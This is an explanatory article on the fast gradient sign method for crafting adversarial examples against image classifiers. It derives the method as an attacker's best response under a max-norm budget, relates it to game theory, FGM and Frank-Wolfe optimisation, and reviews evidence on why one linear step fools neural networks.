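# The fast gradient sign method and its reading as an attacker's best response

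## What is an adversarial attack, and what is a best response?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way of making a trained classifier give wrong answers. It starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly, such as a photograph, and shifts every number in it by the same small amount, up or down, whichever raises the classifier's measure of error. The shift can be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to replace a slow search with a quick calculation.

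The same step also has a description in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties choose. An attacker facing a classifier wants the most harmful change to the input that stays within a limit. Game theorists call that change the attacker's best response. FGSM finds the best response exactly against some simple classifiers and approximates it against others.

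### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. The input is a list of numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. A binary classifier chooses between two labels, conventionally +1 and −1. It computes one score f(x) from the input x and returns +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. The inputs with a score of exactly zero make up the decision boundary. A classifier with more than two labels computes one score per label, usually turns the scores into probabilities, and returns the label with the highest score.

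The function also contains adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training finds good values for them. Training uses a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the classifier does badly on input x with correct label y. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30.

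A high loss usually goes with a wrong label, but not always. With two labels, the classifier is wrong when the probability of the correct label drops below one half, which is when this loss rises above 0.69. With three labels, no single loss value separates right from wrong. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each is right at a loss of 0.92, while one that gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05 is wrong at a loss of only 0.80. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that raising the loss by some amount, as FGSM tries to do, does not guarantee a misclassification, though it is a sensible direction to push in.

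The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each number moves while the rest stay fixed. Because the loss depends on both θ and x, it has a gradient with respect to each, and training and attacking differ largely in which one they use. Suppose a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (0.3, 0.6, 0.4). The score is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.2. Its slope with respect to each weight is the matching input, so raising the first weight slightly raises the score at a rate of 0.3. Its slope with respect to each input is the matching weight, so raising the first input slightly raises the score at a rate of 2.

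The attacks discussed here change the input to raise the loss while keeping the network's parameters fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss on fixed data. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients backwards through a network's layers, can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as readily as the gradient with respect to the parameters.

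### Measuring a small change

A perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, so it is also a list of numbers. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The max norm (ℓ∞) is the largest absolute value among the entries. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation (1, −2, 2) has a max norm of 2 and a Euclidean norm of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

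Enlarging the first entry to get (2, −2, 2) leaves the max norm at 2 but raises the Euclidean norm to about 3.46. Under a max-norm limit, then, an attacker who moves one coordinate by the full amount can still move all the others by the full amount. Under a Euclidean limit, moving one coordinate further reduces how far the others can move. The gap between the two norms widens with the number of coordinates. If an image has 10,000 values and each moves by 0.007, the perturbation has a max norm of 0.007 and a Euclidean norm of 0.7, a hundred times as large.

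Goodfellow and colleagues chose the max norm because of how computers store images. An 8-bit image file records each value at one of 256 levels and discards anything finer. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that precision, the sensor or file would have discarded it, and a classifier has no good reason to react to it. This argument covers only very small perturbations, and what counts as small varies with the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25. They justified this by arguing that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits.

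Both norms only approximate what people notice, sometimes poorly. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can greatly change many of its pixel values without anyone seeing the difference.

### From spam filters to a single gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers constructed adversarial examples against linear spam filters. They call it a misconception that the field began with deep neural networks in 2013 or 2014, as many accounts say. A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, so a spammer who knows the weights can lower the total by adding innocent words.

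Christian Szegedy and a different group of co-authors showed in 2013 that the phenomenon also occurs in deep networks. They found that the best image classifiers of the time misclassified altered pictures that, on some datasets, people could not tell apart from the originals. Several networks often misclassified the same altered picture, even when their architectures or training data differed.

They searched for the nearest image with a wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate this search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is to find the image x′ that minimises the squared Euclidean distance ‖x − x′‖², subject to the classifier assigning x′ the label l and every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. The pixel condition confines the image to a box, hence the name "box-constrained"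 optimisation.

The first condition is the troublesome one, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy's group therefore replaced it with a term in the quantity to minimise:

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l)

The distance term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the loss term moves it towards the wrong label. The constant c > 0 sets the balance between them. The right c isn't known beforehand, so the procedure tries a series of values to find the one that gives an adversarial example at the smallest distance. Each trial is a full run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that takes many steps. The attack worked reliably, but it was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this slowness had kept researchers from making much use of an obvious remedy, training networks on adversarial examples.

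FGSM reduced this to one gradient computation. It takes the slopes of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only their signs, multiplies them by a small number ε and adds the result to the image. The best-known example uses GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, and a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers, the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", and the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence. The two images look the same to a person, so the published figure magnifies the perturbation to make it visible.

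Besides being faster, FGSM solves a different problem from the 2013 search. The 2013 search looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while FGSM fixes a maximum size, ε, and looks for the most damaging change within that limit. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, FGSM does not try to find the least visible perturbation and relies on a small ε to keep the change inconspicuous. The FGSM problem is more convenient for a game-theoretic reading because a fixed limit defines the set of moves open to the attacker.

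### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

Whether an attack is strong or weak depends on what we assume about the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) has a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. The assumptions for the basic form of FGSM are as follows.

The attacker wants the model to give any wrong label, so labeling a panda a gibbon counts as much as labeling it a bus. Szegedy's group instead fixed the label l in advance, which makes theirs a targeted attack. The attacker can change the input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in the max norm. The attack comes after training, and the attacker cannot tamper with the training data or the parameters. Biggio and Roli call attacks at this stage evasion, as opposed to poisoning, which corrupts the training itself.

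The attacker is white-box, meaning it knows the model's architecture and every parameter, so it can compute the gradient exactly. Wiyatno and colleagues concede that real attackers seldom have such access, but they justify the assumption as a way to measure the worst case.

### Games, payoffs and best responses

Formally, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that training on adversarial examples could count as "learning to play an adversarial game", but they did not formally define the game. Pal and Vidal (2020) defined one for binary classifiers in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Their attacker receives +1 if the label changes and −1 if it doesn't, a rule simple enough to use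 in a toy example.

Suppose a defender must choose between two classifiers, A and B, which both label a photograph correctly. An attacker must choose one of three perturbations, all within the budget. Lightening the image fools only A, darkening it fools only B, and adding a faint stripe fools both. The entries are the attacker's payoffs.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighten | +1 | −1 |
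| Darken | −1 | +1 |
| Stripe | +1 | +1 |

The defender's payoff is the negative of each entry, so whatever one player gains the other loses. That makes it a zero-sum game.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. Against classifier A, lightening and adding the stripe tie for the highest payoff, so both are best responses. Against B, the best responses are darkening and adding the stripe. Adding the stripe is therefore a best response to everything the defender can do, which makes it a dominant strategy (in the weak sense, which allows ties). An attacker who has a dominant strategy does not need to know or guess which classifier is in use.

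A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Stripe and A form one, because the attacker already has the maximum and the defender would do no better with B. Stripe and B form another.

Without the stripe, no pair of definite choices is stable. If the defender uses A, the attacker lightens, so the defender prefers B. Against B the attacker darkens, so the defender prefers A again. This game is called matching pennies, and its only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose at random. Each picks either option with probability one half, and the average payoff is 0 to both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Nash with showing in 1950 that every game with finitely many strategies and simultaneous choices has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

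So far each player has chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other chooses after seeing the commitment. In the two-row version of the table, the player who commits first loses for certain, whether it is the defender committing to A or B or the attacker committing to lightening or darkening. With the stripe available, the order makes no difference because the attacker wins either way.

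The white-box setting looks most like a leader-follower game with the defender as leader, because the defender trains and releases a classifier and the attacker inspects it before choosing a perturbation. If the classifier is given, only one column of the table remains, and the attacker's best response is the action with the highest entry in it. Calling FGSM a best response to a fixed classifier is therefore a claim only about the attacker's optimisation problem. It implies nothing about whether the defender has chosen well or whether the two are in equilibrium.

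Actual attackers choose from far more than three rows. In Pal and Vidal's game, an attacker's strategy is a rule that assigns a perturbation within the budget to every possible input, and the payoff is an average over the data distribution. The definition of a best response stays the same, but finding one becomes difficult because nobody can check infinitely many entries in a column one by one, so attackers use a gradient to look for one.

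### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Writers sometimes call FGSM a one-shot attack, and "one-shot" can mean two unrelated things. In machine learning, it means that the attacker computes one gradient and takes one step, which is why Wiyatno and colleagues call FGSM "single-step". In game theory, a one-shot game is played only once. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* uses the term this way, and Pal and Vidal call their game "single-shot" in the same sense.

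The number of gradient steps in an attack is independent of the number of rounds in the game. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed set after each. An attacker may take a hundred such steps on one photograph and submit only the final result, which is a single move in a game played once. Conversely, training a network on FGSM examples involves computing a new one-step attack after every change to the parameters, which can happen thousands of times. The terms "one-step" for the attack and "single-round" for the game distinguish the two.

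A perturbation is a best response if no other perturbation in the budget gives the attacker a higher payoff, regardless of how many gradients the attacker computed to find it. An attacker may find a best response in one step or still miss it after a hundred.

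## How does the fast gradient sign method compute its perturbation?

An attacker with a perturbation budget of ε wants the perturbation δ that raises the loss the most while moving no coordinate by more than ε. Since θ and y stay fixed, the loss J(θ, x, y) is effectively a function of the input alone, L(x). The attacker's problem is:

maximise L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i

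This problem is NP-hard for neural networks in general, as Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) note in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. FGSM replaces the loss with a linear function and solves that easier problem exactly.

### A linear stand-in for the loss

Let g be the gradient of L at the original input, so gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes as coordinate i moves. If these rates stayed constant, the loss after the perturbation would be:

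L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ, where g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

This is the first-order Taylor approximation of the loss, and d is the number of coordinates. L(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise g · δ. (The original paper by Goodfellow and colleagues speaks of linearising "around the current value of θ", which can mislead, since θ stays fixed and it is x that varies.)

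The max norm limits each coordinate separately, so the sum g · δ is largest when every term in it is as large as possible. Suppose ε = 0.1 and gᵢ = 3. The term 3δᵢ is largest at δᵢ = 0.1, where it contributes 0.3. If gᵢ = −3, the best choice is δᵢ = −0.1, which also contributes 0.3. In general, gᵢδᵢ cannot exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Making this choice for every coordinate gives the FGSM formula:

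δ = ε · sign(g)

The linearised loss rises by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁.

A pixel with a slope of 0.001 therefore moves as far as a pixel with a slope of 3. It adds much less to the gain, but moving it doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move the other pixels.

If the attacker's payoff were the linearised loss, this perturbation would be an exact best response to the classifier. With the real loss, it is nearly a best response when ε is small. According to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the loss FGSM reaches is below the maximum within the budget by an amount of order ε². Halving ε should then cut the shortfall to about a quarter. The lemma uses a Taylor expansion, so it assumes a smooth loss, and the constant in front of ε² depends on how sharply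 the loss curves. The lemma can't be used to determine whether a particular ε, such as 0.25 on MNIST, is small enough.

### Why a Euclidean budget removes the sign

Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker must keep δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d² at or below ε², so the coordinates share one allowance. The product g · δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the full length ε:

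δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The linearised loss then rises by ε‖g‖₂. This attack is called the fast gradient method (FGM). *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that when the attack uses a norm other than the max norm, it has no sign operation and its name omits the word "sign".

Under an L2 constraint, coordinates with larger gradients in magnitude move further. Increasing δᵢ slightly raises the linearised loss at a rate of gᵢ and uses up the squared budget at a rate of 2δᵢ. If the ratio of gᵢ to δᵢ were higher for one coordinate than for another, the attacker could raise the loss by shifting some budget towards it. At the optimum all the ratios are equal, so δ is proportional to g.

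Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both formulas from a single one. The ℓp norm raises the absolute values of the entries to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. It is the Euclidean length at p = 2 and approaches the max norm as p grows. Under an ℓp limit, the best step for the linearised loss moves each coordinate in the direction of its gradient entry by an amount proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so the step is proportional to the gradient. As p grows towards infinity the power falls to 0, and since any non-zero number to the power 0 is 1, only the signs are left. As p falls towards 1 the power grows without limit, and the step concentrates on the coordinate with the largest gradient entry. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes,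 therefore changes only one coordinate.

The same ε permits very different amounts of change under different norms. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, attacked an image classifier that was 94.37% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With ε = 64/255, FGSM changed nearly all of the 3,072 values in each image by up to ε and cut the accuracy to 20.9%. A one-step attack with an ℓ1 budget of the same ε changed one value per image and left the accuracy at 92.88%. Because the two attacks were allowed such different amounts of change, this comparison is weak evidence of which makes better use of its budget.

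### A worked example with three coordinates

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant term, and the correct label for the input x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) is +1. The score is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is positive, so the classifier is right. The attacker can change each coordinate of x by at most ε = 0.2.

The classifier assigns the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score. The loss is the logistic loss, which for the label +1 is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or ln(1 + e^(−z)). At a score of 0.6, the probability is about 0.646 and the loss is about 0.44.

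The gradient g of this loss with respect to the input is −w times the probability of the wrong label, 0.354. So g ≈ (−0.709, 0.354, −0.177), with signs (−1, +1, −1). FGSM lowers the first and third coordinates of the input and raises the second, each by 0.2. FGM divides g by its length, about 0.812, and multiplies the result by 0.2.

| | Original | FGSM | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | none | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | (−0.175, 0.087, −0.044) |
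| Input | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | (0.225, 0.387, 0.156) |
| Score | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.14 |
| Loss predicted to first order | – | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Actual loss | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Only FGSM changes the label. It lowers the score by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε, so any budget above about 0.171 makes the score negative. FGM lowers the score by only ε√5.25, or about 2.29ε, so the attacker needs a budget above about 0.262.

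Each method is the best one for its own limit, and FGSM's advantage here comes from having a larger set of allowed perturbations. Its perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.2 × √3 ≈ 0.346. With that length as its limit, FGM lowers the score to about −0.19, which is lower than FGSM reaches, but it moves the first coordinate by about 0.30, which exceeds the max-norm limit of 0.2.

The first-order prediction for FGSM, 0.69, is below the actual loss of 0.74 because the logistic loss gets steeper as the score falls. With ε = 0.1 the prediction is 0.562 and the actual loss is 0.576. The error drops from 0.059 to 0.014, roughly a quarter of its earlier size, as expected for an error of order ε².

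The perturbation is optimal even though the predicted loss is inaccurate. Any perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, and the loss rises whenever the score falls, so the attacker only has to minimize w · δ, a linear problem that FGSM solves exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about logistic regression, the standard model of this type. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

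The worst perturbation can be hard to find even when the model is linear. Lyu and colleagues considered linear regression with several outputs, where the attacker wants to maximise the length of the error vector. One perturbation can enlarge some errors while shrinking others, and finding the worst one means maximising a convex function, a problem with no simple general solution.

### The algorithm

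For a network, an attacker does the following:

1. Forward pass: run the input x through the classifier and compute the loss from its output and the correct label.
2. Backward pass: use backpropagation to carry the derivative of the loss back through every layer to the input. The result, g, has one entry for each input value.
3. Sign: replace each entry of g by +1, −1 or 0.
4. Scaling: multiply by ε and add the result to x.
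5. Clipping: move any value that has left the valid range back to the nearest valid value.

For FGM, step 3 divides g by its Euclidean length instead.

The third step, taking the sign, matters even if the attacker only wants the right direction, because it discards the gradient's size. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, gives the formula without the sign and adds ε · g. Taken literally, that makes the size of the step depend on the size of the gradient. In the worked example, the first coordinate would move by 0.142 instead of 0.2. If the score had been 10, the probability of the wrong label would have been about 0.00005, and the first coordinate would have moved by only about 0.00002. FGSM would still have moved it by 0.2.

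Clipping is necessary because pixel values have limits. For 8-bit images, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, give a formula that keeps every value of the altered image X′ both within ε of the original X and between 0 and 255:

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

With ε = 8, a pixel at 250 would rise to 258, so the formula clips it to 255. FGSM's step never exceeds ε, so only the limits of 0 and 255 matter. The ε terms are needed for attacks that take several steps.

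Clipping reduces the gain, but the clipped perturbation is still optimal for the linearised problem. The valid range shortens the interval in which each coordinate can move, and the best choice is still the endpoint in the direction of the sign. With ε = 0.25 in the worked example, the third coordinate would fall to −0.05. If the valid range starts at 0, clipping returns it to 0, and the score ends at −0.25 instead of −0.275. No other valid perturbation within that budget lowers the score further. Clipping can make an FGM perturbation suboptimal, however, because shortening one coordinate's move frees some of the shared Euclidean budget, which an optimal attacker would use on other coordinates.

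If gᵢ is zero, changing coordinate i does not affect the linearised loss, so any move between −ε and ε is equally good. The usual convention, as in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022), is to set sign(0) = 0, which leaves the coordinate unchanged. If every entry of g is zero, FGSM returns the original input, while FGM would divide by zero and needs a safeguard in the code.

A pixel with a nonzero gradient can still end up unchanged, because clipping can undo its step. When Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked logistic regression on MNIST, FGSM changed an average of about 476 of the 784 pixels. They don't explain why the rest stayed the same, but clipping could account for most of them. Roughly four-fifths of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and clipping returns a black pixel to 0 after a downward step. If half of the black pixels receive a downward step, about 470 pixels change.

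Nearly all of the attack's computation is one forward and one backward pass. An attack that computes K gradients, such as PGD with K steps, needs K of each. The saving matters most in training, where the defender may need new adversarial examples for every batch. Lyu and colleagues estimated that generating one-step perturbations with a straightforward implementation roughly doubles the training time.

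### Aiming for a particular label

The attack so far raises the loss for the correct label and accepts any mistake. To make the classifier give a chosen label t, the attacker lowers the loss for t, so the step goes against the gradient:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The minus sign appears because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so lowering the loss for t raises the probability of t.

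With only two labels, the two versions give the same perturbation. In the worked example, the loss for the label −1 rises with the score, so its gradient is a positive multiple of w. Subtracting ε times the sign of that gradient gives (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), as before.

With many labels they differ, and the attacker has to pick a target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used either a random label or the least likely label according to the classifier. Targeting the least likely label helps avoid trivial successes. ImageNet has many similar categories, so if any mistake counts as a success, the attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

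Making a model predict a particular wrong label in one step is hard. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) chose random target labels for 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images. FGSM produced the target label for 21.5% of the MNIST images with ε = 0.3 and for 1.2% of the ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, whereas the multi-step attacks they tried, including PGD, always succeeded. FGSM is usually used to cause any mistake rather than a particular one, so these figures understate how often it causes a mistake.

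### FGSM as one Frank-Wolfe step

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a general method for optimising a function over a bounded convex set in 1956. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a box or a ball. The survey *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) lists adversarial attacks with a norm limit among the method's applications.

To maximise the loss, the method starts from some allowed perturbation δ₀ and repeats two operations. It first computes the gradient g at the current point and finds the allowed perturbation v that maximises g · v. It then moves part of the way towards v:

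δₖ₊₁ = (1 − γₖ)δₖ + γₖv

The step size γₖ lies between 0 and 1, so the new point is a weighted average of two allowed perturbations and must itself be allowed.

FGSM solves the problem of finding v. If the allowed set is the max-norm box, then v = ε · sign(g). With δ₀ = 0 and γ₀ = 1, the first step gives δ₁ = v, so FGSM is one full Frank-Wolfe step, as Chen and colleagues point out. If the allowed set is a Euclidean ball instead, the same step gives FGM. The common step sizes γₖ = 2/(k + 2) start at 1, so a longer Frank-Wolfe attack on the box that uses them begins with FGSM and then corrects it.

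At the original input, the predicted gain ε‖g‖₁ equals the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is the largest improvement in the linearised objective that any allowed move from the current point can achieve. Chen and colleagues use this gap to judge whether an attack has converged. When the gap is zero, no allowed move gives a first-order improvement, but the attack can still have missed the highest loss in the box, since a loss with several peaks can have a zero gap at each of them.

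Later steps change the result from the FGSM perturbation only if the gradient's signs change along the way. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts show that, under a max-norm budget, a Frank-Wolfe attack produces a weighted average of the sign perturbations computed at each step, however many steps it takes. With the step sizes above, γ₁ = 2/3, so the result after two steps is one third of the first sign perturbation plus two thirds of the second. A coordinate whose gradient is positive at the first step and negative at the second ends at ε/3 − 2ε/3 = −ε/3, while one whose gradient stays positive ends at ε.

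## Why can one linear step fool a nonlinear network?

FGSM finds the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss, but a neural network is not linear. The slopes at the original image could change long before the step reaches the edge of the budget, and the attack would then push many pixels the wrong way. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are too close to linear over short distances for this to protect them, and that their inputs have so many coordinates that tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' vulnerability on extreme nonlinearity.

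### Many small changes add up

Against a linear classifier with score w · x, FGSM changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the three-coordinate example. For n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, this change is εmn. It grows in proportion to n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white. Each pixel moves the score by 0.001 on average, but all of them together move it by 0.784. This is enough to lower a score of 0.4 to −0.384. In a logistic model, the probability falls from 0.60 to 0.41 and the label changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same m and ε would move its score by about 150.

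Random noise of the same size changes the score very little. If each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, the contributions tend to cancel, and the expected change in the score is zero. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.1, the standard deviation of the change is εm√n = 0.028, so FGSM moves the score 28 times as far as typical noise does. This factor is √n, so it is about 388 for the photograph. A classifier can therefore be reliable on noisy images and still fail on a perturbation no larger than the noise.

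Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums. Sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, and designers tune them to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that a perturbation designed for a linear model would also fool networks built from any of these units.

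### The evidence from 2014

The first attack results came from undefended networks that are now of historical interest. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit, an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. (The CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.)

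Goodfellow and colleagues also trained maxout networks on noisy digits to test whether this would protect them. After training with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, the error rate on FGSM examples was 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%. Both are close to the 89.4% for training without noise, as one would expect if random noise rarely points in the harmful direction.

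High error rates show that the gradient points towards mistakes, but not that the network is nearly linear along the way. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of a 4 along the FGSM direction, with ε running from negative to positive values. At each point they recorded the maxout network's ten class scores before their conversion into probabilities. The scores traced straight segments joined at corners. This was partly inevitable, because a network made of weighted sums and maxima is piecewise linear along any line. The more informative finding is that the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε.

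Along the line that Goodfellow and colleagues traced, adversarial examples filled long unbroken stretches. This counts against a 2013 suggestion from Szegedy's group that such examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare but close to every point. The published plot follows a single image, so it illustrates near-linearity but does not show how common it is.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors come from quirks of individual networks, which would cancel out in an average. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and attacked their combined output. The error rate was 91.1%.

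They also tried a classifier that does not behave linearly. A radial-basis-function (RBF) network gives a class a high score only near a stored centre point, and the score fades in every direction away from it. With ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network got 55.4% of FGSM examples wrong on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. (Confidence can fall this low because the ten class outputs don't have to add up to 1.)

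I give the RBF result limited weight because the network was still wrong more than half the time, and a single linear step is a weak test of a strongly curved function. A multi-step attack might have done more damage. RBF networks also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, and every model curved enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

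### Does the score grow as fast as the attack?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the dimension argument unconvincing. An attacker has to outweigh the image's original score, w · x, which is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, the score grows in proportion to n too, so the ratio between the attack's effect and the original score stays constant.

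They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

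Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near 0 for the left half and near 1 for the right. If the weights were exactly 0 and 1, a black image would score 0 and a white one 5,000, with the boundary at 2,500. The attack shifts the score by εmn, which is 0.5 × 10,000 × ε, or 5,000ε, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary. That turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also place such an image halfway between the classes.

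Enlarging an image, however, adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours, so the new terms in w · x mostly have the same signs as the old ones and the score grows like n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms have mixed signs and largely cancel, as they do for noise, so the score grows only like √n while the attack's effect still grows like n.

A single linear step therefore succeeds only if the score stays close to linear over the length of the step and is small compared with the total change that the slopes allow within the budget. High dimension guarantees the second condition only when the weights and the input are unrelated. The clearest case is networks with random weights, about which there are theorems.

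### One gradient step on random networks

A network with random weights has not learned to classify anything, so fooling it means flipping the sign of its output f(x) with a perturbation much shorter than the input. For a random linear function, the shortest such perturbation is typically about ‖x‖/√n long, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input and n is its number of dimensions. For n = 784, that is about 1/28 of the input's length. The theorems show that perturbations of about this length can also flip the output sign of many nonlinear random networks.

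In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for a fixed input x, gradient flow flips the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, so it continually updates its direction. The proof requires the gradient to stay large near x but allows its direction to change, so it supports multi-step attacks more than FGSM.

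The result for one step came from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of k units with Gaussian weights, and the output adds up the units' responses with random signs and divides by √k. The input has length √n. With high probability, three things hold:

- The output f(x) is of constant size, however large n is.
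- The gradient also has a roughly constant length.
- For smooth activation functions, the curvature is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

For example, when n = 10,000, the input has length 100. Suppose the output is 0.8, the gradient has length 1, and the curvature is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. To first order, a step of length 1 against the gradient brings the output to −0.2. Curvature can change that result by at most ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005, so one step flips the sign with a perturbation only 1% as long as the input.

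With a smooth activation function, the theorem allows any width above a constant that grows more slowly than exponentially in n. ReLU networks have corners where the curvature is undefined, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly. This required the hidden layer to be wider than n by a factor of about log²n, but still not exponentially wide. In their experiments on random networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 input units and 50 hidden units, a step along the gradient flipped every input they tried. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, but these needed more input units and wider layers.

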